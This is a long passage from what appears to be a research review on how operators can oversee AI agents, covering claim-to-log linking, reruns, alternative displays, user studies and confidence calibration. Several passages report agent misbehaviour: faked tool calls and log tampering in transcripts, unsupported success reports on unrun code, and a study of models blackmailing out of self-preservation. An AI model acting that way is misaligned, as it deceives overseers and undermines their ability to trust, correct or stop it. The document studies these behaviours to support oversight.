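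Agents may even interfere with the record of what they did, so a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Linking claims to entries

A report would be easier to check if each claim linked to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking a claim about an action, such as "booked flight B", to the tool call that carried it out, and a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", to the action that verified it. They also propose that the display mark any outcome claim that no action verified.

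The software could build these links from information it already has:

1. It gives every log entry an identifier and a time.
2. The agent attaches an identifier to each claim in its report.
3. The software confirms that the entry exists and, for an outcome, that the check ran after the last change to the work.
4. The display shows the entry beside the claim, or marks the claim as unverified.

Comparing the times would catch cases where an agent vouches for code without having run the final version. This happened in four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents in AgentSWE.

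*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a way to detect later changes to session logs. A statement about a code change cites each log by its digest, a short value calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the log afterward, its digest no longer matches the one cited. This method does not detect errors that were already in the log when the software calculated the digest.

Wording also matters, because a report can link to a real test and still claim more than the test showed. For the plugin in the table, Yang and colleagues suggest writing "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms" and adding that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. They also built a detector that compares reports with records. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to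 find such claims, the same model caught 60%. No one has yet tested whether the detector or the proposed wording improves people's decisions.

Links from claims to log entries cannot show what a report leaves out. To find omissions, the software has to start from the log and list important actions that no claim mentions. Irreversible commands are a practical place to start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's search for commands such as forced overwrites and bulk deletions matched only 1,148 tool calls, about one for every five sessions, and an operator could read all of those. But such a list would not include the search that excluded the night flights, because it looks like any other search.

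## Can an agent show the options it did not take?

An agent can show options it passed over, but how much an operator can learn from them depends on where they came from. Software that compares plans before acting can keep a record of the comparison, while a model that lists alternatives only when someone asks may be inventing them. Running the agent again from the same point shows what else it could have done, but takes more computation. Two experiments from 2026 showed participants decisions that an AI had made without asking. Participants in one reported considering more alternatives, and those in the other gave less weight to a single extreme result. The displays also required more mental effort in both experiments.

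### Where alternatives come from

| Source | Example from the invented rebooking run | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A planner or tree search | Scores for flights A, B and C | What the software compared |
| The chain of thought | "A is cheaper but has a connection" | What the model wrote before it chose |
| A question to the model afterwards | "I also considered the train" | A plausible story, unless the log supports it |
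| Repeated runs from the same point | B 11 times, A 7 times, C twice | What could have happened |

A planner is a program that works out possible courses of action and compares them before carrying one out. Suppose the rebooking agent used a planner that added €150 to the fare for a change of planes and picked the lowest total. Flight A would score €460, B €420 and C €560. An operator who saw those scores would know that the agent had compared all three flights and given no weight to refunds, and that C would have won if a refund were worth more than €140. Because the scores decided the choice, the operator wouldn't have to rely on a written explanation of it.

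Some language models can also generate and reject plans before they act. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes one that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Its traces include the rejected plans and where each one branched off from the main plan. The model did generate these options, but its reasons for rejecting them may be wrong. The researchers could check the model's predictions only for the plan it carried out, because nobody ran the others.

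Options in a chain of thought are weaker evidence, because a model may have settled on an answer before it writes out a comparison. The reasons it gives may also have little effect on what it does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario in which they sometimes resorted to blackmail. When the researchers removed statements about self-preservation from the models' reasoning, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and let the models continue, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences in which a model formed a plan had more effect. Similarly, an agent that writes "I rejected A because of the connection" could be giving its real reason, or the remark could have made no difference to the booking.

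If an operator asks "What else did you consider?" after the booking is complete, the model composes a new answer and may mention a train it never considered during the run. The operator can check the log for a train search, but if there isn't one, they can't tell whether the model considered the train silently or came up with it when asked. The answer may still be a useful suggestion for next time.

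### Running the same choice twenty times

A model's output varies, so an operator can find out what else an agent might have done by letting it choose again:

1. The software saves everything the agent had just before the choice, including its prompt and the search results.
2. It restores that state in a copy of the task that cannot make real purchases.
3. The agent continues from there, and the software records which flight it picks.
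4. The software repeats this 20 times.

In the invented example, the agent picks flight B in 11 of the 20 reruns, A in seven and C in two. The instructions therefore did not determine the choice. Because nine of the reruns differed from the agent's original choice, the operator has good reason to review it.

The reruns measure how consistently the agent chooses, and an agent can consistently choose badly, so the result does not mean that B has a 55% chance of being the right flight. The reruns also don't show what the agent considered in the original run. It may never have considered C, even though C came up twice in the reruns.

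Twenty reruns give only a rough estimate of the agent's tendencies. If it picked B 11 times out of 20, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. An option it chooses 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 reruns. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, so a developer can make an agent look more decided by lowering the temperature.

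The starting point matters even more. All 20 reruns begin after the search that excluded night flights, so none can end with a night flight. To test that assumption, the software would have to restart from before the agent set the search hours. It should also start before the model has written any comparison of the flights. If the saved text already includes "B looks best", the agent will probably choose B nearly every time.

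Reruns of this kind show what the agent tends to choose, but not what would have followed from choosing something else. To find that out, the software has to impose the alternative. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes such a method for agents that write software. It restores the state at a selected step, makes the agent take a different action, and lets it finish the task. The difference between the two results is then:

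effect of the choice = result of the original run − result of the run with the alternative

The method uses this difference to train agents, but an operator could use it too. If the software made the rebooking agent choose flight A, the rest of the run might show that the connection arrives too late for the meeting. That run would be only one sample, because the agent's later steps could differ if it ran again.

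Changing a sentence of reasoning is harder than changing an action. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated a deleted idea later, so the researchers had to regenerate the text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. They also found that sentences written by people or taken from other contexts usually had less effect than replacements the model produced itself. An operator who deletes "B is direct" from the reasoning and still gets B therefore can't conclude that directness didn't matter.

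Reruns quickly become expensive. If the trip has 12 decision points, 20 reruns from each would take 240 partial runs. If the original run cost €0.40 and each rerun repeats half of it on average, the reruns would cost €48, as much as 120 full runs, to check a single €420 ticket. Macar and colleagues used 100 continuations for each sentence they studied, and doing the same for each decision point would take 1,200 partial runs. Even that would test only one decision at a time, whereas three options at each of 12 points give 531,441 possible combinations.

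### Why this flight and not that one?

People who ask why an agent chose one option often have a particular alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". He argued that a good explanation of why one occurred rather than the other must cite a difference between their causes. Tim Miller brought this work to AI researchers' attention in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people's questions about causes usually have a foil, even if unstated.

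The right explanation for an agent's choice depends on which alternative the operator has in mind. "B is direct" could explain why the agent chose B over A, but not over C, which is also direct. The price could explain why it chose B over C. An agent that gives only one reason for booking B may therefore not answer the operator's question.

The operator may also ask about an option that the agent never generated. Suppose an overnight flight, D, costs €240, and the operator asks why the agent didn't book it. The agent never compared B with D, because its search didn't return D. The accurate answer is "I searched only for daytime departures". A model may instead reply that night flights are tiring, which sounds as if it had considered D and rejected it.

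Operators often think of options the agent didn't list because they know something it doesn't, such as that a traveller always sleeps well on planes. A display that lists only the agent's own alternatives leaves these options out, so operators need a way to add one and see what would happen.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that simulates alternatives to the actions of agents trained by reinforcement learning. A user can ask "What if we set the voltage of pump 1 to 2.5?" and see the simulated result. For some questions, a language model first has to write a program for the alternative behaviour. The program may do something other than what the user asked, in which case the simulation answers the wrong question. In a test of ten such questions, adding a second model to check the program helped correct these errors.

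### Showing decisions while the agent works

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a display of decisions that an agent had made without asking. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* describes Sidecar, a side panel for people waiting a minute or more for an agent to finish. A second, faster model read the conversation, the available reasoning and the work in progress, then listed choices that the user's instructions had not specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a potluck dinner needs. The panel also suggested new directions and let users chat about the task without interrupting the agent.

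Sixteen people from a large technology company took part. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and another without it, for about 15 minutes each, and the researchers balanced the order. Afterwards, participants rated both experiences on seven-point scales:

| What participants rated | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | p-value |
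|---|---|---|---|
| Considering alternatives they would have missed alone | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| Noticing unrequested choices by the AI | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |
| Understanding the AI's work during the wait | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |

The increases in alternatives considered and mental demand remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 survey items, but the increase in noticing unrequested choices did not. This is disappointing because that item comes closest to measuring what the list of decisions was meant to achieve, although a sample of 16 could easily miss a modest effect.

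The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game the agent was building early enough to intervene, whereas without Sidecar he had understood only when he saw the finished screen. But a designer with no coding background was happy to leave decisions about an algorithm to the agent, and wanted to know instead where it had got the fonts and spacing.

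Participants also spent less of their waiting time in other browser tabs (13% compared with 35%), which may have given them more time to think about the task, whatever the panel showed. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of the decision list from that of the chat or the suggestions. They also didn't measure how readily people accepted the agent's choices. Participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ reliably between the two conditions, and five mentioned the tool's novelty as a reason for using it.

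### Showing alternative results afterwards

The University of Washington study did measure deference. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with some knowledge of statistics to interpret analyses that they believed an AI had designed. The analyses examined whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. Experts had identified several defensible ways to analyse each data set, and the answers ranged from positive to negative.

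Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and a "path map" for the other. The map set out three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each and its result. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. Participants estimated the answer before and after seeing the display, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved towards the extreme result:

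weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts with an estimate of 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. The average weight was 0.28 lower when participants saw several analyses, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. The standardised effect of −0.63 is very large by the team's benchmarks. Participants' final estimates were also closer to the middle of the full set of results.

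They spent about 138 seconds longer on the map. On nine-point scales, they rated the difficulty of the material 0.67 points higher and the difficulty caused by its presentation 0.41 points higher. The effort that helps people learn may also have risen slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to be sure. Two-thirds of participants still preferred the map.

When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a different variable or statistical model, and ten made a more general suggestion. This strongly supports displaying alternatives, because a full account of one analysis did little to prompt people to think of another. However, seeing that defensible analyses disagreed barely widened the range of answers that participants considered plausible.

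The design probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use, where an agent's single result will often fall near the middle of the range and leave less error for a map to correct. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by discarding extreme values of the weight of advice. The questions had no single correct answer, so the study shows that people moved away from an extreme but not that they made better decisions.

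Human experts had written the alternatives, so no agent had to find them. An agent that missed an option during the task might also fail to show it afterward. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no clear difference between three analyses and nine. Some of the estimated effects were medium-sized by the team's benchmarks, but the plausible range for every effect included zero. They suggest that a small sample is a promising compromise, which is reasonable but needs a larger test.

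Showing alternatives can also help people choose the answer they already wanted. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and two worried that people could run many analyses and report only a convenient one. A traveller should choose a flight by preference, but a company shouldn't judge whether a medicine works that way.

People may also miss alternatives that are in the log. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers to review long runs by a scientific agent. The agent postponed an average of 22.2 options per run and ruled out 6.2. One interface showed these only as text in the log, and the other also showed them as branches of a tree. Participants often missed the options in the log. They gave the interface with the tree a median score of 6.0 for making decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the log alone.

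Thirteen of the 14 participants also reported a lower workload with the tree, unlike those in the other two studies. This is probably because everyone in this experiment had to review a long run, and the tree made that easier. Sidecar and the path maps instead gave people extra material to think about. The Atlas results are all self-reports, so they don't establish that the tree helped anyone catch an error. Microsoft researchers have tested whether displaying an agent's assumptions helps people catch errors, and a later section covers their results.

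### Ask first or show later?

An agent can also deal with an unstated preference by asking about it. "Are night flights acceptable?" takes a few seconds to answer and avoids the wrong booking. But an agent that asks about every gap in its instructions soon becomes a nuisance, and the operator has to stay available. Mirsky and colleagues describe the choice as a balance between the value of the missing information and the cost of an interruption. A simple version is:

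value of asking = chance that the answer changes the choice × loss avoided − cost of interrupting

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the traveller would accept flight D, which is €180 cheaper than B. Asking would save €54 on average, and two minutes of the operator's time might cost €2, so the agent should ask. If it is only choosing between two seats, and the wrong one would bother the traveller as much as losing €1, it should pick one and show the choice later.

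Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues favour showing alternatives after the agent has finished, because this lets it work without interruption. They also point out that people may not know what they want until they see the options. Their example is a teacher who asks for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes the children live in the state and returns the residents' price. The teacher checks that this matches the website, tells the agent to buy the tickets, and then has to pay a surcharge on arrival. If the agent had shown both prices before the purchase, the teacher would have recognised the mistake without having to anticipate it.

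In that example, "afterwards" means after the search but before the purchase. For irreversible steps, it is probably best for the agent to prepare the options, then pause and show them. With a refundable ticket such as C, it could book first and show the alternatives later.

Neither the Sidecar study nor the path map study compared its display with an agent that asked questions, so they can't show which works better. Both approaches also depend on recognising what to ask about or show. If nothing identifies the search hours as an assumption, the agent won't ask about night flights or list them.

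### Choosing which decisions to show

Operators don't need to see every choice. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with AI, recommends showing choices that materially change the result beside the part of the chart they affect, and giving lesser details on request. Two participants got opposite trends because ChatGPT averaged each year's values in one session and added them up in the other. An agent following this recommendation would state beside the chart which method it used, but would leave out details like the shade of blue unless asked.

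The method that takes the least compute to find important choices is to have a model read the run and pick them out. *SE-Agent* (2025) includes a prompt for identifying the single most influential decision point, with its step number, the reason it matters and its effect on the solution. The model's answer may be wrong. Du and colleagues found that models were poor at identifying consequential reasoning steps from the text alone, although actions such as tool calls may be easier to judge.

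Software can also learn to predict what reruns would show. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a system trained on 163,815 events from 37 families of runs. It ranks events by how much a rerun would probably change the outcome. On families it had not seen before, its recall was 0.93 when it could pick only five events, so it found nearly all of those the reference method marked as important. The system does not yet cover reruns whose results vary by chance, as a language-model agent's normally do.

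*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a predictor where full reruns would take too many resources, and checks a random selection of the predictions against real reruns to correct the predictor's errors. The aim is again to train agents, but a company could use a similar combination to decide what to show operators.

For the rebooking trip, the software could first remove decisions that the instructions or company policy had already settled, then those that make no practical difference, such as the order in which the agent opened two web pages. Suppose this reduces the 12 decision points to three: the search hours, the flight and the seat. Twenty reruns from each would take 60 partial runs instead of 240.

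Those reruns could still draw attention to the wrong choices. The agent might choose different seats half the time but search only daytime flights in all 20 reruns. A display that showed only the choices that varied would include the seat and leave out the search hours. The software should therefore also try alternatives that the agent never chooses by itself. One extra search without the time limits would find flight D and show the operator that the assumption about night flights could be costing €180.

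## Can an agent state its confidence accurately, and do people use it well?

Agents can state a probability that their work will succeed, but on long tasks the figure is usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three coding agents that succeeded at 22–35% of their tasks. When the same models reviewed the finished work, they put the chance of success at 61–77% on average. Agents that search the web are better at telling their good answers from their bad ones, but only once they have finished. Showing people an agent's uncertainty about an answer can prompt them to check it, which helps if the answer is wrong.

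### What makes a confidence score good?

Suppose that an agent announces 90% confidence on each of 100 runs, and 70 succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the announcements are from the results. It sorts runs into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of runs in the bin × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

Here all the runs fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The Brier score works on single runs instead, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

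Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

Each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81, so the average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

If the agent had stated 70% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.21. It would be perfectly calibrated, but an operator with time to check 50 runs would have to pick them at random and would find about 15 of the 30 failures. Suppose a second agent states 90% confidence on 50 runs, of which 45 succeed, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 succeed. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.17, and an operator who checks the 50% group finds 25 of the 30 failures.

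The second agent has better discrimination. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. The agent that always says 70% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the second agent's is 0.74.

An agent that reports nearly the same confidence for every task can be well calibrated and still not help operators tell which runs will fail. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B forecast its success at every step of simulated household tasks. Its AUROC was 0.293, meaning its forecasts tended to be higher on the runs that failed. The researchers then applied a standard correction that can rescale forecasts but not reverse their order. This brought the calibration error below 0.001, so a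 buyer who compared only calibration errors would have ranked this forecaster first. But the error fell only because the correction moved nearly every forecast to about 11%, the average success rate in the data.

### Where the number comes from

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for a number or a phrase | Only the agent's text | Very low | Tends to be high and rounded |
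| Read the probabilities the model gave its own words | Access to those probabilities | Very low | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about the result |
| Run the task several times and compare results | Repeatable runs | One full run per sample | All the runs may share a mistake |
| Read the model's activations with a probe | Access to the model's internals, and past runs with known results | Low once trained | May fail on new kinds of task |
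| Have a separate checker review the work | A second model or a test program | An extra review | A plausible result can mislead it |

Lin and colleagues also note that a stated number can shift with what the user seems to want to hear. Word probabilities are sensitive to irrelevant differences, such as wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", each wording gets a lower probability even though both give the same answer. Developers of closed models also generally don't give customers the full probabilities.

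Whether repeated runs agree is harder to judge for actions than for answers. Different database queries can return the same result, and the same request can return different results if the data changed in between. Software therefore needs a rule for each task that defines which actions count as the same.

Probes need so little compute that they can run at every step. However, Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict success in long tasks with tools. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) takes a more direct approach by training its probe on activations from the part of the text where the agent chooses its action. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) combines features from the whole run, such as sudden changes in confidence between steps, instead of relying on the final step.

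Asking an agent to state its confidence takes the least computation and can also be the best method. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on five open-weight models and three sets of difficult research questions. The confidence that agents stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat the word-probability measures in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For two of the models, the researchers also measured agreement among eight runs. Stated confidence beat agreement on both sets of web-browsing questions but lost to several agreement measures on a set of expert-level exam questions.

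That ranking doesn't always hold. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that, for a small model with no special training, word probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence. A company would have to compare the methods on its own tasks.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Many systems score each step, but an operator usually wants to know about the whole task. If an agent takes 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Steps are rarely independent, though, because each one builds on what the agent has already done. For two steps, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

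chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two steps, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With both rates at 95%, the chance that both steps succeed is 90.25% if they are independent and 95% if they always fail together. The range is much wider over 20 steps. If all the steps fail in the same runs, 95% of runs succeed, but if each run contains exactly one failure, none do. In both cases, an agent that states 95% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated about its steps.

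Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a household simulation where software can calculate whether a step took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gave Qwen3.5-9B a 49% chance of getting through 20 steps without such a mistake, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

Those calculations multiplied measured success rates. If a system multiplies the agent's own confidence scores, any overconfidence compounds. For an agent that reports 98% confidence in each step but succeeds 95% of the time, the calculation would give a 67% chance of completing 20 independent steps, almost twice the real 36%. In a separate test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the chains.

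Agents can also repair a mistake and still complete the task. In the ALFWorld runs that included a mistake, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about a third of the way through on average, and Llama-3.1-8B about a fifth of the way through. Both models had stated roughly 85% confidence in the mistaken action. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing the damage, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Harder tasks may also cause both more mistakes and more failures.

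A designer who wants one score for the whole run therefore needs an alternative to multiplying the step scores. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider the last step's score, the average and the lowest. The lowest suits a task that one bad step would ruin, but it stays low even after the agent has fixed the error. When Li and colleagues tested research agents, the last score discriminated best at the end of a run.

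### Uncertain about what?

A single percentage can combine doubts that need different responses. Suppose the rebooking agent is 98% sure that flight B is still available for €420, 90% sure that B will arrive in time for the meeting, and 60% sure that the traveller would refuse a night flight. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 53%. An operator who sees only "53%" can't tell which doubt to address.

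The availability of flight B is a question of fact, so the agent can search again. Whether B will arrive on time is a consequence that no search can settle today, so the agent might pick an earlier flight or a refundable ticket. Only the traveller or the operator can say whether night flights are acceptable, so the agent has to ask. Lin and colleagues similarly recommend a clarifying question for an ambiguous instruction, a search for missing knowledge, and a repeated query or second source for an unreliable tool.

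Published tests of confidence mostly cover the first two kinds of doubt. They check whether a code change passes its tests or an answer matches the key, so the researchers have decided in advance what counts as success. An agent could score perfectly on such a test and still be far too sure that the traveller dislikes night flights.

Confidence in the next action and confidence in the whole task can also be wrong in opposite directions. Late in the ALFWorld runs, the models' confidence was too low for individual actions and far too high for finishing the task.

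### Predicting success on long tasks

Kaddour and colleagues tested predictions of success before, during and after a run. They gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run tests. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, it also saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the proposed change.

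| Average prediction | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, when asked if the change was correct | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, when told to look for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Claude's prediction at the three-quarter mark was the only one in the table that was too low. Confidence fell about as much during runs that succeeded as during runs that failed, so the fall was little use as a warning.

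The predictions were also poor at separating good runs from bad, with an AUROC of 0.53–0.64 before the work and 0.51–0.58 after an ordinary review. Reviewing the result seemed to make each model slightly worse at this, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. It raised the estimate to 82% after reviewing a plausible change, but the change failed.

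Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its predictions more realistic but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered predictions by about the same amount on good and bad changes. A statistical correction fitted to known results worked much better for that model, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug search. With the other two models, predictions fell more on bad changes than on good ones, as an operator would want, but this difference could be due to chance.

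A second opinion from another model did not protect against wrong predictions. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the change would pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or before, but the overconfidence is not unique to their set-up. They report that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found it in every model tested, both before and during coding tasks. A more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. On one set of questions that require facts from several articles, Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly and Qwen2.5-32B 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

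Results for research agents are more hopeful at the end of a run but similar before it. In Li and colleagues' tests, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. The AUROC for stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at completion, probably because the agents had kept changing direction until then. On one set of browsing questions, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and the average was 8.5 per run. One agent, looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, reported confidence falling from 70% to 55% while it tried searches that it later dropped. It then found the right man and finished at 95%.

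The research agents' final confidence distinguished successes from failures much better than the coding reviewers' did, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure why. A research agent can often find a page that confirms every part of its answer, while a code change has to pass tests that the reviewer could not run. The research agents also rated their own work, whereas the coding reviewers were fresh copies of the model. If the ability to check explains the gap, operators should trust an agent's final confidence more when the agent has been able to check its result.

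The number of steps an agent has taken may predict failure better than the agent's own forecast, because struggling runs go on longer. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that step count predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77 for the two models, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the models' own forecasts. On the shorter question-answering tasks, the models' forecasts did at least as well as step count. Operators can already get the step count from the action log, so any confidence score should have to predict failure better than step count does.

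### Training and a faint signal

Developers can train agents to make better forecasts. Hathidara had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task several times and state its confidence at every step. The training rewarded each statement according to how the attempt turned out:

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

This reward is based on the Brier score, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. In a live version of ALFWorld, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its task performance did not decline.

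The improvement in discrimination is harder to interpret. On recorded runs of a simulated shopping task, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. A predictor that knew only how far the run had got and how long the outputs were reached 0.80, but the trained model was not merely using those clues, since its AUROC was still 0.81 after Hathidara statistically removed their influence. In the other two simulations, the clues alone predicted success better than the trained model did, and removing their influence left it with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.68. In live tests, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to remove the effect of difficulty. The trained model had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, which helps an operator decide what to delegate. It was much weaker at recognising when a particular attempt was going wrong, which an operator needs when supervising a run.

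*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) found that models had a little self-knowledge on factual questions even without such training. The study showed eight models documents that contradicted known facts and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer. The models tended to give 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, fame no longer predicted the rating, but the rating still correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the fact beforehand.

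That correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Jeripity Venkata also found that models wrote nearly identical reasoning when they reached opposite answers to the same question, and concluded that people monitoring a model should read its confidence rather than its argument. That is a good reason to distrust the argument, but the correlation is far too weak to use for deciding which answers to check. The study didn't involve agents or long tasks.

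### When is a check worth its cost?

If p is the true probability that a run succeeded, an operator should check it when:

(1 − p) × loss from an undetected failure > cost of checking

If a failed run loses $500 and a check costs $10, the operator should check any run whose chance of success, p, is below 1 − 10/500 = 0.98. If the display shows 99%, the expected loss appears to be $5, so the operator skips the check. But if the true figure is 90%, the expected loss is $50, and skipping the check costs the operator $40 on average.

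The rule assumes that a check always finds the failure in time. If it finds only 60% of failures, the benefit shrinks in proportion and the threshold drops to about 0.967. Rounding also matters when thresholds are this high, because an agent that never reports more than 95% confidence would trigger a check on every run.

Discrimination saves money when checks are expensive. Suppose that a check costs $100, which lowers the threshold to 0.80, and return to the agents with 70 successes in 100 runs:

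- The agent that always says 90% leads the operator to check nothing. The 30 failures cost $15,000.
- The agent that always says 70% leads the operator to check everything, which costs $10,000.
- The agent that says 90% for half the runs and 50% for the rest leads the operator to check only the second half. The checks cost $5,000 and the five missed failures cost $2,500, for a total of $7,500.

Operators who follow the rule never see the results of the runs they skip, so they won't discover that a stated 99% is really 90%. They need to check a few of those runs at random. If the true success rate is 90%, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 18% if it is 99%. At $10 each, the checks cost $200, which is worth spending. Distinguishing 97% from 99% would take hundreds of checks, so a display that gives such precise figures for a new kind of task probably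 doesn't have enough data to support them.

Lin and colleagues trace the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 and point out that it can mislead when the operator could intervene at several moments. Two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ in what a check would achieve. For example, an agent can close a file it opened by mistake but can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than stepping in when confidence dropped partway through. Restarting uses only extra computation if the agent has just been reading web pages, but if it has been buying tickets, the operator may already have a €420 seat from the first attempt.

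### What people do with displayed doubt

An early experiment showed that the way AI answers express doubt can change people's decisions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

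In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue from an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145 that cues like "I'm not sure" motivate users to verify an agent's answer. Verification had positive effects on the user's experience. People who verified using the agent's own explanation reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked the information sources, but found the process more seamless.

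The lower trust is somewhat surprising, because an explanation might be expected to reassure people. Relying less on an agent helps only when the agent is wrong, so lower trust isn't necessarily a benefit. Checking a source gives the user evidence that the agent didn't write, so higher trust after such a check may be justified. Asisof and colleagues stress that users need some expertise to verify answers efficiently, which is a problem for operators who delegate work because they can't do it themselves.

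Words that express confidence are easy to read but imprecise. The best evidence comes from research on climate reports, which use phrases such as "very likely" for defined ranges of probability. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that members of the public in 24 countries took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Adding the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. An operator applying the checking rule needs a number anyway, because "fairly sure" could fall on either side of the threshold.

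Colour, shading or other marks can also show which part of a result is doubtful. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues propose eight visual conventions for summaries written by language models, intended mainly for intelligence analysts. The next section covers tests of uncertainty displays with operators of uncrewed vehicles.

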